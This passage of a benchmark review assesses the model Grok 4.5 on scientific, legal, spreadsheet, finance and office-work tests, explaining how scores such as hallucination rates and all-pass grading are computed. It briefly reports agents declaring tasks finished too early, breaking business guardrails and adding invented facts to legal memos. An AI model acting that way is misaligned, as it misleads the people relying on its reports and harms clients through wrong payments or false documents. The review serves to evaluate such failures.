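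SciCode is more relevant to everyday scientific work, since many researchers would use an agent mainly to write analysis code. Grok 4.5 scored only slightly above half on it. Mistakes in such code can be hard to notice, because a program with the wrong formula may still run and produce a reasonable-looking graph.

Terminal-Bench-Science may be the best current test for a research agent. Its 70 tasks are based on real scientific practice in fields including the life sciences, engineering and the earth sciences. The agent works in a terminal, and its work must pass every check for a task to count. Artificial Analysis lists no score for Grok 4.5 on this test or on HLE-Diamond, the cleaned-up set of 1,000 questions that has replaced Humanity's Last Exam in its index.

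### Why one hallucination rate is 1% and another 54%

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. SpaceXAI reported a hallucination rate of 0.98% for Grok 4.5, compared with 1.14% for GPT-5.5 and 3.35% for Opus 4.8. On launch day, Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 54% for Grok 4.5 on its own test, AA-Omniscience. Both Grok 4.5 figures can be correct because they are percentages of different things.

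SpaceXAI's figure measures how often the model makes unsupported claims when answering a single request for information. A separate grader compares the answers with retrieved or known facts. SpaceXAI has not published the questions, how many there were or whether the model could search for the answers. Without the number of questions, we can't tell whether the lead over GPT-5.5 is meaningful. With 1,000 questions, for example, Grok 4.5 would have given about ten bad answers and GPT-5.5 about eleven.

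AA-Omniscience is a benchmark of difficult factual questions on 42 topics, including science, health, law and software, and the model may decline to answer. Its hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't answer correctly, including those it declined.

Grok 4.5 answered 52% of the questions correctly and gave wrong answers to 54% of the rest, or about 26% of all the questions. The test's overall index is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so Grok 4.5 scored 26. Grok 4.3 answered 35% correctly and had a hallucination rate of 25%, meaning that it gave wrong answers to 25% of the rest, or about 16% of all the questions. Its index was therefore 19, or 18 using Artificial Analysis' unrounded figures.

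| Out of 100 questions | Grok 4.3 | Grok 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 35 | 52 |
| Wrong | 16 | 26 |
| Declined or only partly answered | 49 | 22 |
| Wrong, as a share of right and wrong answers | 32% | 33% |

Grok 4.5's hallucination rate is more than double Grok 4.3's, but when either model gave an answer, it was wrong about a third of the time. Grok 4.5 answers much more often. It correctly answered many questions that Grok 4.3 had declined to answer, and got others wrong. Artificial Analysis says this pattern is common, with larger models having more knowledge but also more confidence in it.

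Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. The index penalizes a wrong answer as much as it rewards a right one, which gives Grok 4.5 a score of 26 and Grok 4.3 a score of 18. In research, a wrong reaction temperature can waste weeks, while a right one may save only the few minutes needed to look it up. If a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a right one does good, Grok 4.5 scores 52 − 78 = −26 and Grok 4.3 scores 35 − 48 = −13. Grok 4.3 then does less harm, but it would be better still not to rely on either model's memory.

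A researcher can avoid much of this risk by giving Grok 4.5 the relevant papers, or having it search for them, and then checking its claims against the text. SpaceXAI's 0.98% figure suggests the model can be very reliable under some conditions, but the company has not described those conditions well enough for a laboratory to reproduce them. AA-Omniscience is the better guide to how the model handles specialist questions from memory. The benchmark's questions are deliberately hard, so the model's error rate on routine ones should be lower.

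Artificial Analysis has since halved the test to 3,000 questions, removing many that had become too easy. Scores on the new version aren't comparable with the July figures.

### Data analysis, and a probable copying error

SpaceXAI also tested how well Grok 4.5 can make predictions from data. This is the closest the card comes to testing data science, one of the uses Cursor advertised. The test, RelBench, spreads data over several linked tables, as in a shop's records of customers, products and orders. The model has to forecast something from them, such as which customers will buy again, and the grader compares the forecasts with results the model has not seen. Grok 4.5 scored 38.4%, behind Opus 4.8 at 40.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 41.8%, but well ahead of Grok 4.3, which scored 27.8% in the first version of the card.

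DeepSearchQA tests whether a model can answer questions by combining the results of several searches, a skill researchers need when they review the literature. On 14 July, SpaceXAI reported a score of 85.3% for Grok 4.5, between GPT-5.5 (87.8%) and Opus 4.8 (84.8%). In its revision six days later, it reported 38.4% for Grok 4.5 and 40.7% for Opus 4.8, and left out GPT-5.5.

Those two new scores are identical to the two models' RelBench scores, which did not change between the versions. Someone at SpaceXAI most likely copied them into the wrong chart. The company also added a footnote in the revision saying that it ran DeepSearchQA on its own implementation. A different set-up could have changed the scores, but it would be a remarkable coincidence for both to match RelBench to the decimal point.

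The original 85.3% is therefore more believable, though it also comes from SpaceXAI. The difference matters a lot to anyone who wants the model to search the literature, because 85.3% means about six correct answers in seven, while the other figure means fewer than four in ten.

SpaceXAI also has an internal test of AI research, with 29 tasks based on its engineers' work, such as debugging the systems that train its models. It again published a chart without printed scores. The chart's scale runs only from 40% to 57.5%, a range of about five tasks, so small differences look large. SpaceXAI excluded the tasks that OpenAI's models refused, which favored those models, but it also chose the tasks and ran every model in its own harness, Grok Build.

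## How well does it do legal work?

At launch, SpaceXAI claimed first place for Grok 4.5 on Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark, which tests agents on the kind of work law firms give to junior lawyers. The claim was gone from the launch page by the next day. Grok 4.5 probably did lead one version of the test, but only briefly and with a score of about 13%.

### From a partner's request to a finished memo

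*Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes a benchmark of 1,250 tasks in 24 areas of legal practice. The Harvey team split real client matters into jobs that a partner would give to an associate, a junior lawyer. Experts then wrote about 75,000 criteria for grading the work. *CS224R Final Writeup*, a Stanford course paper, gives the exact figures as 1,251 tasks and 74,990 criteria, or about 60 per task.

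In Harvey's benchmark, the agent gets an instruction of about 50 words and a folder of files, some of them irrelevant. It must work out which files matter and produce a finished document, such as a memo or a marked-up contract. Most earlier legal tests consisted of short questions. Fable 5 scored 88.56% on one of these, LegalBench, but 11.25% on a version of Harvey's benchmark, according to Vaquill, a company that sells legal AI.

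One task concerns the fictional sale of Crestview Software Solutions for $458 million. Many commercial contracts have a change-of-control clause, which gives the other side rights if the company changes hands, such as a customer's right to cancel or a lender's right to demand early repayment. The buyer needs to know about these clauses before it commits to the deal.

The agent receives background on the deal and a data room, the collection of documents a seller opens to a buyer. It holds eight important contracts and other files, such as an annual report, that may matter. The agent has to find the change-of-control clauses, judge how serious each risk is and recommend what to do. It then writes a memo for the deal team and the board, with a summary and an analysis of each contract.

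Harvey planted nine legal issues in the files and wrote 57 criteria for the memo. One of the easy issues is that an exclusive licence becomes non-exclusive after the sale. An agent can read every contract correctly and still fail at harder tasks, such as adding up the financial exposure across all the contracts or reconciling contracts that define a change of control differently.

### Why one miss fails the whole task

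Harvey uses all-pass grading, which counts a task as complete only if the work meets every criterion. Grupen and colleagues argue that a report that identifies eight of ten risks is not 80% useful, because a missing risk could change the economics of the deal or be discovered after closing.

This rule turns a small error rate into a large failure rate. If an agent has a 92.4% chance of meeting each criterion, and the chances are independent, its chance of meeting all 57 is

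0.924^57 ≈ 0.011

or about 1%. Grok 4.5 completed about 13% of tasks in July, and other models with criterion pass rates between 90% and 94% completed 5% to 14%. That suggests their failures cluster in some tasks and leave others almost untouched. For example, an agent that met 99% of the criteria in a fifth of the tasks and about 91% in the rest would still average 92.4%, but it would complete about 12% of the tasks.

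Part of the explanation is that tasks vary in length. Even if the same agent met each criterion independently of the others, it would complete a task with 30 criteria about 9% of the time. Some subjects also seem to be easier. The 44 models in Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), a later version of the test, completed an average of 30.5% of the tasks on energy and natural resources, more than the 27.1% that the best of them completed across all subjects.

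Law firms would benefit from knowing which tasks Grok 4.5 does almost perfectly, but the private test sets are too small to show this. They have only five tasks in each practice area, so completing one more task would raise the area's score by 20 points.

All-pass grading also magnifies mistakes by the graders, which are language models. If a grader wrongly failed 1% of the criteria that a memo had met, a flawless memo would pass a 57-criterion task only 56% of the time. Some tasks in the private set were also impossible to pass at first, because each had at least one criterion that no agent could satisfy. Harvey later removed 17 such criteria.

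All-pass grading fits work that goes straight to a client better than work a lawyer will check first. A draft that misses three of 57 criteria may still save an associate hours, and a formatting mistake counts as much as a missed risk. But the criterion pass rate is too generous, because an agent doesn't mark what it missed. A lawyer who receives a memo that meets 92% of the criteria has to go back to the contracts to find the other four or five, which was much of the original job.

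### Was Grok 4.5 really first?

SpaceXAI did not say which version of the benchmark its claim was based on, which models it had compared or what Grok 4.5 had scored. At least two outside firms were running Harvey's test at the time, and their results differed.

On 7 July, the day before Grok 4.5 launched, Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) put Fable 5 first with 14.2%, well ahead of Opus 4.8 and GLM 5.2 with 7.5% each. A copy of the firm's leaderboard, which is weaker evidence than the leaderboard itself, put Grok 4.5 at 13.3%. The benchmark has 120 tasks, so Fable 5 completed 17 and Grok 4.5 completed 16, which means Grok 4.5 would have been second. The firm's launch-day article on Grok 4.5 gave no legal score.

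The claim fits better with results from the other firm, Vals AI, which also tests models independently. According to Vaquill, its leaders on 1 July were Fable 5 with 11.25% and Opus 4.8 with 9.58%. Vals AI evaluated Grok 4.5 on launch day, and the model's July score of 12.92% would have put it ahead of both. Unless another model had overtaken Fable 5 that week, Grok 4.5 was first on Vals AI's version, so that version is the most likely basis for the claim.

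Harvey may also have run the test itself. Musk repeated the claim on X and added that Grok "has always been very strong on law". *Elon Musk*, Kalak's news report on the post, attributed the ranking to the benchmark's developers but gave no score. Harvey (2026) reported that Fable 5 scored 13.3% and Opus 4.8 scored 10.4% in its own run in June. Grok 4.5 would have needed more than 13.3% to lead that run.

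If the claim rested on the Vals AI leaderboard, it was out of date by 9 July, when Vals AI (2026) reported a new high of 20.00% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.1. The claim appears in a copy of the launch page from 8 July but not in one from 9 July. Losing first place would explain the removal, but SpaceXAI has not given a reason. In the same revision, SpaceXAI added results from SWE-Marathon and a note on where its rivals' scores came from, so it may have been checking all the comparisons and found this one hard to support.

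Grok 4.5's lead over Fable 5 on the Vals AI version was too small to mean much anyway. It was 1.7 points, or two tasks out of 120, and the standard error of a score near 13% on 120 tasks is about 3 points. Even Muse Spark's 7-point lead over Grok 4.5 is not statistically significant. Grok 4.5 was one of the best models at this work in July, but we can't determine its rank much more precisely from these scores.

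Grok 4.5 scored lower than Fable 5 on the largest collection of tasks. On Mercor's *Harvey LAB* board in late August, Fable 5 scored 14.4%, Grok 4.5 10.7% and Opus 4.8 9.4%, while the newer Opus 5 led with 17.8%. Mercor describes a public set that had grown to 1,749 tasks by late October. If Mercor ran at least 1,250 of them in August, a gap as large as the one between Fable 5 and Grok 4.5 would rarely occur by chance.

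Public tasks have a different weakness, because developers can train on them. The Stanford paper describes an attempt to do this with a small open model. The companies have not said whether they trained Grok 4.5 on any of Harvey's tasks, which came out two months before the model's launch. The private sets used by Artificial Analysis and Vals AI are safer in this respect, but much smaller.

### How the versions differ

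In July, Artificial Analysis and Vals AI each used 120 private tasks from Harvey, but they ran and graded them differently.

| | Artificial Analysis, July | Vals AI, July |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | Its own, called Stirrup | Harvey's |
| Tools | Code execution | File and command tools, and skills for Word, Excel and PowerPoint |
| When the history got too long | The harness condensed it | The attempt failed |
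| Judges | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Fable 5 | 14.2% | 11.25% |
| Opus 4.8 | 7.5% | 9.58% |
| Grok 4.5 | 13.3%, from a mirror | 12.92% |

Artificial Analysis left out Harvey's special tools because it wanted to measure the model's own ability. It also requires the exact file name given in the task, so an agent could fail for saving a perfect memo under the wrong name. Vals AI follows Harvey's procedure more closely. It averages its two judges' verdicts, so a task that only one judge passes counts as half.

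These choices did not make either version harder for every model. Fable 5 scored three points lower on the Vals AI version than on the Artificial Analysis version, while Opus 4.8 scored two points higher. We therefore can't convert scores between the versions by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

Both firms have since changed their tests, and their new scores are not comparable with the old ones. On the Vals AI version of 19 November, Gemini 4 Argon led with 27.08%, and Grok 4.7 was ninth of 44 models with 18.33%. In early December, OpenAI's Astra for Law 6.2 led Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* with 20.8%, and Grok 4.7 was eighth with 9.4%.

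Grok's score has risen five points since July on Vals AI and fallen four on Artificial Analysis, but neither change shows whether the model got better or worse, because the benchmark versions differ. Vals AI's new version has several changes that should raise scores. Harvey removed the 17 impossible criteria and replaced a source document that did not match its task. The harness now condenses a long history instead of ending the attempt, and it prompts a model to continue if it stops too early. Vals AI reran all 44 models from scratch, but Grok 4.5 was not among them, so the results don't show how much better Grok 4.7 is than Grok 4.5.

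Artificial Analysis made its version stricter. It also replaced its single judge with a panel of GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, so Grok 4.7 now helps grade its own work. The firm says it found minimal self-preference, and it averages the three verdicts to limit any bias.

### Documents that pass but contain invented facts

Artificial Analysis's biggest change was to add a check for hallucinations, which neither firm's July version had. Harvey's criteria list what a correct document must contain, so an agent could meet all of them and still add a deadline or payment that appears nowhere in the files.

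Artificial Analysis now checks every document against the task's source files. One "material" hallucination, meaning one that would mislead a reader on a substantive point, reduces the task's score to zero. The firm added the check after Harvey's studies with legal professionals found that hallucinations were a primary factor in which work they preferred.

The effect seems to be large. The table compares five models on the two current versions.

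| Model | Vals AI, no separate hallucination check | Artificial Analysis, with the check | Material hallucinations per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Wonder | 23.75% | 10.0% | 0.89 |
| Qwen 4 Max | 21.25% | 9.4% | 0.36 |
| Grok 4.7 | 18.33% | 9.4% | 0.74 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 16.25% | 15.0% | 0.06 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 5.00% | 7.2% | 0.75 |

The hallucination counts come from Artificial Analysis. Where it tested several effort settings, the table gives the highest. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same on both versions, while Muse Wonder, Qwen 4 Max and Grok 4.7 scored roughly half as much or less with the check as without it. Claude Fable 5.2 does not fit the pattern, since it hallucinated as often as Grok 4.7 but scored higher on the stricter version. The harness and the judges must account for some of the differences too.

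Grok 4.7's rate of 0.74 is a serious problem for legal work. If its hallucinations were spread randomly across documents, about half of the documents would contain at least one that misled the reader about something important. Many of these documents would otherwise look good, because Grok 4.7 met 92.8% of the criteria. It cost $8.20 per task, more than GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored higher and cost $6.35 at its highest setting. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 11.1% for $1.92.

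We can't assume that Grok 4.5 invented facts at the same rate as Grok 4.7, which has a different base model. But invented facts would not have lowered its July scores as long as the documents met the criteria. Grok 4.5 tends to guess at difficult factual questions, which is a reason to check its legal documents for invented facts.

Harvey's benchmark also involves little legal research, because the agent works from a closed set of files and Vals AI switches off internet access. A good score is therefore weak evidence that Grok 4.5 can find the right cases and cite them correctly, which is where the Ontario lawyer's documents went wrong. The 24 practice areas are also only a sample, since large firms have hundreds.

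### Other tests and lawyers' opinions

Grok 4.5 also led on the legal tasks in a separate test by Snorkel (2026), a company that makes data for training and testing AI. Snorkel ran the models on about 2,000 workplace tasks and counted a task as passed only if the model got a perfect score. Grok 4.5 passed 29% of all the tasks, compared with 22% for GPT-5.5 and 21% for Opus 4.8. But Snorkel ran Grok 4.5 in Grok Build, at SpaceXAI's request, and the other two models in a different harness, which may have given Grok 4.5 an advantage.

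Some evidence suggests that skill on Harvey's benchmark carries over to other legal work. Harvey trained a model from Kimi K3, an open Chinese model. According to Harvey, the new model also did substantially better than Kimi K3 on two tests it had not seen in training: the corporate law part of Mercor's APEX-Agents and Redline Bench, from the company Crosby. Harvey made both the model and the original benchmark, but the result is what we would expect if the benchmark measured skills that apply beyond its own tasks.

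Bob Ambrogi, a lawyer and journalist writing for the legal technology site LawNext (2026), called the benchmark the most ambitious public attempt yet to measure legal agents. He also pointed out that Harvey sells legal AI and that its team decided what counts as good legal work. This matters less for Grok 4.5 than it might for some rivals, because Harvey thanked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, among others, but not SpaceXAI, for contributing to the benchmark or related research.

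Thomson Reuters, which has its own legal benchmark, CoCoBench, objects to relying only on criteria that a document either meets or fails. An answer can name the right doctrine but apply it wrongly, or cite a real case that does not support the point. Thomson Reuters (2026) argues that a score can hide such faults but that an experienced attorney would notice them. The company has a commercial interest in this argument, but the problem is real. Comparing a memo with its source files would catch an invented clause but might miss a bad argument based on a genuine one.

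Lawyers' opinions of Grok 4.5 are hard to find, and there seems to be no published review of its work comparable to the assessment of Fable 5 that Harvey's lawyers made in June. They praised Fable 5's drafting and its handling of large sets of documents, but found it less reliable at complex calculations, such as multi-step tax computations. Harvey wrote that it had seen the same weakness across frontier models, so it is worth checking for in Grok 4.5. The post that Musk cited included stories from users who had Grok review legal documents and prepare court filings. Kalak rightly treats these as individual experiences, not as an assessment of the model.

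Harvey's analysis of earlier models suggests that agents do better legal work when they review their drafts. *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) compared the steps agents took with whether they completed the task. Agents that checked their draft and then revised it had an all-pass rate 1.5 points higher on average, while those that drafted without any later review had a rate 1.2 points lower. These differences are large given that the best model completed only 7.1% of tasks. They are only correlations, and a more capable model may both revise more and write better. Still, telling Grok 4.5 to check its draft against the contracts and correct it takes little effort.

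## How well does it handle finance, spreadsheets and other office work?

Cursor recommended Grok 4.5 for finance, but neither Cursor nor SpaceXAI published a test of financial analysis. Vals AI and Mercor both ran such tests. Grok 4.5 was about as good as Opus 4.8 at building a financial model in an empty workbook, but far worse at filling in a workbook someone else had laid out. It also scored far below Anthropic's best models on investment banking tasks.

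### What SpaceXAI claimed about Excel, PowerPoint and Word

SpaceXAI says that Grok Build, which uses Grok 4.5 by default, can build complex Excel models that draw on web research and use formulas across several sheets, and that it leaves notes in the workbook "for future reference". The company also says that the model builds complex PowerPoint diagrams from native shapes and writes clear prose in Word.

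Native shapes are PowerPoint's own boxes, arrows and text, which a colleague can move or relabel. A diagram pasted in as a picture may look the same, but the colleague would have to redraw it to change a single word.

These claims describe what the files contain, not whether the analysis in them is right.

### How one wrong cell spreads

An agent can build a financial model without clicking through Excel. Vals AI's *Excel Modeling Benchmark* (2026) tests agents on the financial models that investment banks and private equity firms use. The agents do nearly all their work with two tools. They use a command line to read the source files and write the workbook, and a second tool to open the workbook and recalculate its formulas so they can check the results. They tend to write most of the model early and then make smaller edits.

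A good workbook needs correct numbers and live formulas, which calculate results from the inputs so that changing one assumption updates everything that depends on it. A reader should be able to trace each input to its source. The sheets should also link consistently, so that the valuation uses the same revenue as the forecast. Bankers colour-code cells to make this easier to check. One of the benchmark's tasks asks for blue typed-in numbers, black formulas, green links to other sheets and red checks.

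A small invented forecast shows why the links matter. A company has revenue of $100 million in 2026. The agent assumes growth of 10% a year and an operating profit margin of 20%, and values the company at eight times its 2029 profit. The growth rate is in cell B2 and the margin is in B3. The agent mistakenly refers to B3 in the formula for 2028 revenue, so revenue grows by 20% that year.

| $ million | Correct | With the wrong reference |
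|---|---|---|
| Revenue, 2027 | 110.0 | 110.0 |
| Revenue, 2028 | 121.0 | 132.0 |
| Revenue, 2029 | 133.1 | 145.2 |
| Operating profit, 2029 | 26.6 | 29.0 |
| Value of the company | 213.0 | 232.3 |

An error in just one of the five formulas makes four of the five results wrong and overstates the company's value by $19 million. Excel shows no error message, and a reviewer who looks only at the final value would probably miss the mistake, because 20% growth is not absurd.

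Typing in a number instead of a formula causes a different problem. If the agent had typed 121 for 2028 revenue, the forecast would be correct today, but the figure would still be 121 after someone lowered the growth rate to 5%.

### Strong in an empty workbook, weak in a template

Financial experts wrote the tasks for the Excel Modeling Benchmark and a reference workbook for each. Vals AI expects each spreadsheet model to take a human expert at least five hours to build. The published scores come from 51 private tasks, and each agent does every task in two ways. In one, the agent builds the whole workbook from scratch, and a language model grades the result against a list of checks, with partial credit. In the other, the agent fills in the expert's workbook after Vals AI has removed all the values and formulas, and its score is the share of graded cells whose values match the expert's.

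| Model | Overall | From scratch | In a template | Cost per test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 18.4% | 29.4% | 6.8% | $0.63 |
| Grok 4.5 | 52.9% | 67.3% | 38.3% | $1.55 |
| Grok 4.6 | 62.7% | 70.8% | 54.7% | $3.06 |
| Grok 4.7 | 67.0% | 67.8% | 65.6% | $6.48 |
| GPT-5.5 | 64.5% | 66.8% | 61.8% | $3.27 |
| Opus 4.8 | 69.4% | 67.4% | 71.1% | $12.06 |

Grok 4.5 matched Opus 4.8 on work done from scratch but scored 33 points lower on work done in templates. Every model that ranked above it overall did at least as well on the template work. By October it ranked 53rd of 77 models overall, but it would have ranked 22nd on the from-scratch scores alone.

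Grading is stricter in template mode in one way. When an agent builds a spreadsheet from scratch, a formula can earn credit for using the right input cells even if the numbers in them are wrong. In a template only the values count, so one early mistake can make dozens of cells wrong. The same rule applied to Opus 4.8, which did better in templates than from scratch, so Grok 4.5 seems to have had particular trouble with other people's layouts. It may have left cells empty or put correct figures in the wrong rows.

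The model also used far fewer tokens per test than Opus 4.8, at 1.55 million compared with 8.47 million. That can't fully explain the result, because OpenAI's later GPT-6 Astra used only 1.27 million and scored 75% in templates.

This weakness matters because many banks and finance departments have their own templates. SpaceXAI's claim was about building Excel models, and the score for building them from scratch supports it fairly well. A company that wants an agent to complete its existing workbooks has good reason to test Grok 4.5 first on a finished workbook whose answers the company already knows.

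Grok 4.5 also made the kind of mistake shown in the invented forecast. When building workbooks from scratch, it passed 85% of the checks on formulas but only 60% of the checks on numbers. Opus 4.8's results were almost the same, at 87% and 61%, so both models often produced well-constructed workbooks with wrong answers.

Grok 4.5's scores varied widely by type of analysis. It scored 65% on merger models and on summaries of a seller's data, but only 41% on discounted cash flow models, which value a company by its expected future cash. Its lowest score was 39%, on comparable company analysis, which values a company by the prices of similar ones after adjusting their accounts to match. Opus 4.8 scored 66% and 73% on these last two types of analysis. The two models were only five points apart on leveraged buyouts, which are purchases made largely with borrowed money, mainly because Opus 4.8 was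 weak there too.

Grok 4.5 cost $1.55 per test, about an eighth as much as Opus 4.8. But OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored 67.1% at 37 cents per test, so it was a better option for buyers who wanted cheap spreadsheets. Vals AI warns that even high scores mean "substantial but incomplete work", because the grading gives partial credit.

SpaceXAI has since fixed much of the template problem. Between Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.7, the template score rose by 27 points, while the from-scratch score barely changed. Grok 4.7 cost four times as much per test, which reduces its price advantage. Claude Fable 5.2 took the lead in November with 77.4% on the current version of the benchmark, which uses a new judge model, according to Vals AI's *Independent Evaluation, Unbiased Benchmarks*.

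### Questions about company accounts

A junior analyst also spends a lot of time looking things up in company filings. Vals AI's *Finance Agent v2* (2026) tests this with 450 private questions. A typical question is how efficiently Home Depot and Lowe's managed their inventories in 2024. The agent can search the filings and the web, look up share prices and use a calculator. The graders mark some facts as dealbreakers, and an answer that gets any of them wrong scores zero.

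Grok 4.5 appears to have scored about 48%, according to Vals AI's page on the model. Opus 4.8 scored 53.9% and Fable 5 56.3%, so Grok 4.5 was closer to its rivals here than on spreadsheets. All of them were unreliable on the hardest questions. In June, the best score on financial modelling questions was about 23%, and no model answered more than about 46% of all questions perfectly.

Grok 4.7 later reached 52.3%, still slightly below Opus 4.8. Vals AI has since revised the questions and changed the judges, and Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first in its November results with 69.5%.

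SpaceXAI's claim about Excel models included web research, and another experiment suggests that how well a model does such research depends heavily on its search tool. Vals AI gave four models the same finance tasks twice, once with the developer's own search tool and once with Exa, an independent tool. Grok 4.5 scored 32.1% with its own search and 41.9% with Exa. Fable 5 improved almost as much, from 44.8% to 53.6%.

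Changing the search tool therefore closed most of the gap between Grok 4.5 and Fable 5 with its own search. Customers who build their own agents can make the same change. It is especially worth considering for financial models, because a wrong figure from the web spreads through a workbook just as a wrong cell reference does.

### Tasks written by bankers

*APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Fennelly and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of long tasks written by investment banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers. The agent must navigate a realistic set of files and use several applications. Mercor, which created the benchmark, found that Grok 4.5 passed 34.2% of the tasks on the first attempt and ranked seventh.

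Grok 4.5 passed 37.3% of the investment banking tasks and ranked fifth. Fable 5 passed 53.8%, Opus 4.8 50.6% and GPT-5.6 Sol 42.3%. If a third of the benchmark's 480 tasks are in banking, the standard error of the difference between Grok 4.5 and Opus 4.8 is about 5.5 points, so the 13-point gap between them is unlikely to be due to chance.

Mercor also published average scores, which include partial credit. Assuming every passed task scored 100%, these averages show roughly how close Grok 4.5 came on the tasks it failed.

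| Field | Tasks passed | Average score | Average on failed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment banking | 37.3% | 44.2% | 11% |
| Management consulting | 39.9% | 56.2% | 27% |
| Corporate law | 25.4% | 52.2% | 36% |

When Grok 4.5 failed a banking task, it usually got very little right, probably because many of these tasks end in a few figures that depend on a long calculation, which leaves little to get partly right. A human analyst could therefore reuse less of a failed banking task than of a failed consulting or legal one.

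The result is still a big improvement on Grok 4, which passed 17.0% of the banking tasks. Artificial Analysis runs its own version of the benchmark, and Qwen4 Max, from the Chinese company Alibaba, led it in late November with 59.1%, according to *APEX-Agents-AA Benchmark*. Artificial Analysis and Mercor may run the tasks differently, so that score is not directly comparable with Mercor's 34.2% for Grok 4.5.

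Some claims about Grok and finance rest on much weaker evidence. The title of DualEntry's *Elon Musk's Grok Beat ChatGPT & Claude at Accounting (2026)* (2026) doesn't specify which Grok model won. DualEntry sells accounting software and runs the test itself. Even the top score was below 85%, which the company presents as a reason for caution.

### Documents, slides and analyses

GDPval-AA is the closest published test of SpaceXAI's PowerPoint and Word claims. OpenAI and professionals from various industries developed its tasks, which cover 44 occupations. The public set has 220 tasks that require the model to produce documents, slides, diagrams and spreadsheets like those people make at work, according to Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard*.

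There is no single right answer to most such tasks, so Artificial Analysis uses pairwise grading. Two models do the same task, and the grader picks the better result without knowing which model produced it. The firm turns the wins and losses into Elo ratings, a system invented for chess. On the usual Elo scale, the share of comparisons that model A should win against model B is

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

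where R_A and R_B are the two ratings. On launch day Artificial Analysis rated Grok 4.5 at 1543 and Opus 4.8 at 1600. The gap of 57 points means that Grok 4.5 should produce the better result about 42% of the time. Against Fable 5, with 1760, it should win only about 22% of the time, and against Grok 4.3, with 1085, about 93%.

For ordinary office documents, then, Grok 4.5 was a reasonable substitute for Opus 4.8 at a much lower price. But the ratings are relative, and a model can win a comparison with a poor presentation if the other one is worse, so a manager can't tell from a rating whether the slides are good enough to show to a client. The ratings also combine many occupations, so strength in one could hide weakness in another.

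SpaceXAI reported an Elo rating of 1539 for Grok 4.5 in the first version of its model card, on 14 July, and 1535 in a revision six days later, without explaining the change. The rating probably changed because Elo ratings shift as new models join and Artificial Analysis makes more comparisons. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, appears only in the revised chart. The change makes almost no difference, since at 1535 Grok 4.5 would still be expected to win about 41% of comparisons with Opus 4.8.

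In August, Artificial Analysis rated Grok 4.6 at 1753, second to Claude Opus 5, though the ratings of Fable 5 and another rival were too close to Grok 4.6's to rank the three reliably. At that rating, Grok 4.6 should beat Grok 4.5 in about three out of four comparisons. In September, the firm reset the scale so that ratings would change less as it added models (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Ratings from July and August therefore can't be reliably compared with current ones.

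### Projects that last for weeks

Most GDPval-AA tasks stand alone, but an analyst's work often builds on earlier work. Artificial Analysis created AA-Briefcase to test this kind of connected work. It simulates projects that would take people several weeks, with many linked tasks and thousands of source files. The grading combines a list of criteria with pairwise comparisons, and covers correctness and the quality of the analysis and presentation.

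On launch day, Artificial Analysis said it would soon test Grok 4.5 on AA-Briefcase. The first result it highlighted was for Grok 4.6, which scored 1577 in August, about level with Fable 5 and behind the Claude Opus 5 models. Artificial Analysis found Grok 4.6 consistently strong in all parts of the grading, so its score reflected good analysis as well as good-looking slides.

We can't assume that Grok 4.5 would have done nearly as well. Grok 4.6 has the same base model, but further training raised its score on the Excel Modeling Benchmark by ten points. By September, Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 led AA-Briefcase, followed by GPT-6 Astra and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3.

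### Following a bank's rules

In τ³-Banking, the customer-service test in SpaceXAI's model card, the agent has to find the bank's rules in a large collection of documents before it changes a customer's records. A customer might ask for a refund that the rules allow only for certain accounts. Because the test is about finding and applying rules, a high score is not evidence of skill in financial analysis.

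Grok 4.5 passed 32.6% of the tasks, the highest score on launch day. SpaceXAI's revised card adds GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 33.0%.

| Model | τ³-Banking |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.0% |
| Grok 4.5 | 32.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 31.3% |
| Opus 4.8 | 27.6% |
| Fable 5 | 26.8% |

Grok 4.5 ranked near the top but failed about two-thirds of the tasks, so it was not ready to serve a bank's customers. Five weeks later, Grok 4.6 scored 50.7%, just behind Qwen3.8 Max at 51.3%. Grok 4.6 still failed almost half the time, and in a bank each failure could mean a wrong payment or a wrongly refused request.

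AutomationBench-AA measures whether an agent finishes a job and, separately, whether it breaks any rules, which can be worse than leaving the job unfinished. The benchmark comes from Zapier, a company that connects business software, and has 657 tasks in 40 simulated applications, such as Gmail, Slack and Salesforce. Each task has objectives to complete and guardrails, or business rules, to follow. For instance, an agent told to pay approved invoices might pay them all but also pay one that is in dispute.

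Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AutomationBench-AA* (2026) came out two days before Grok 4.5, so the launch results include Grok 4.5's predecessor but not Grok 4.5. Fable 5 led with 48.6%, and Opus 4.8 scored 48.5%. The score counts only objectives completed without breaking a guardrail. Fable 5 completed 73% of the objectives when guardrail violations are ignored, and Opus 4.8 broke an average of 0.55 guardrails per task.

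Grok 4.3 took the fewest turns of any model, about 13 per task. Its results suggested that it was declaring tasks finished too early, so Artificial Analysis did not treat the low count as efficiency. For the same reason, SpaceXAI's claim that Grok 4.5 needs fewer steps is not enough to show that it is more efficient.

Finance was the hardest area for all the models. On average they completed about a third of the finance objectives, compared with around 60% in customer support and operations. Scores have risen quickly since then, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon led in late November with 79.3%, according to Artificial Analysis' *AutomationBench-AA*. Some small, older models had the fewest violations, averaging 0.00 per task. A low count is reassuring only if the agent also completes the work, because an agent that does very little will break few rules.

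## What did early users report about long tasks?

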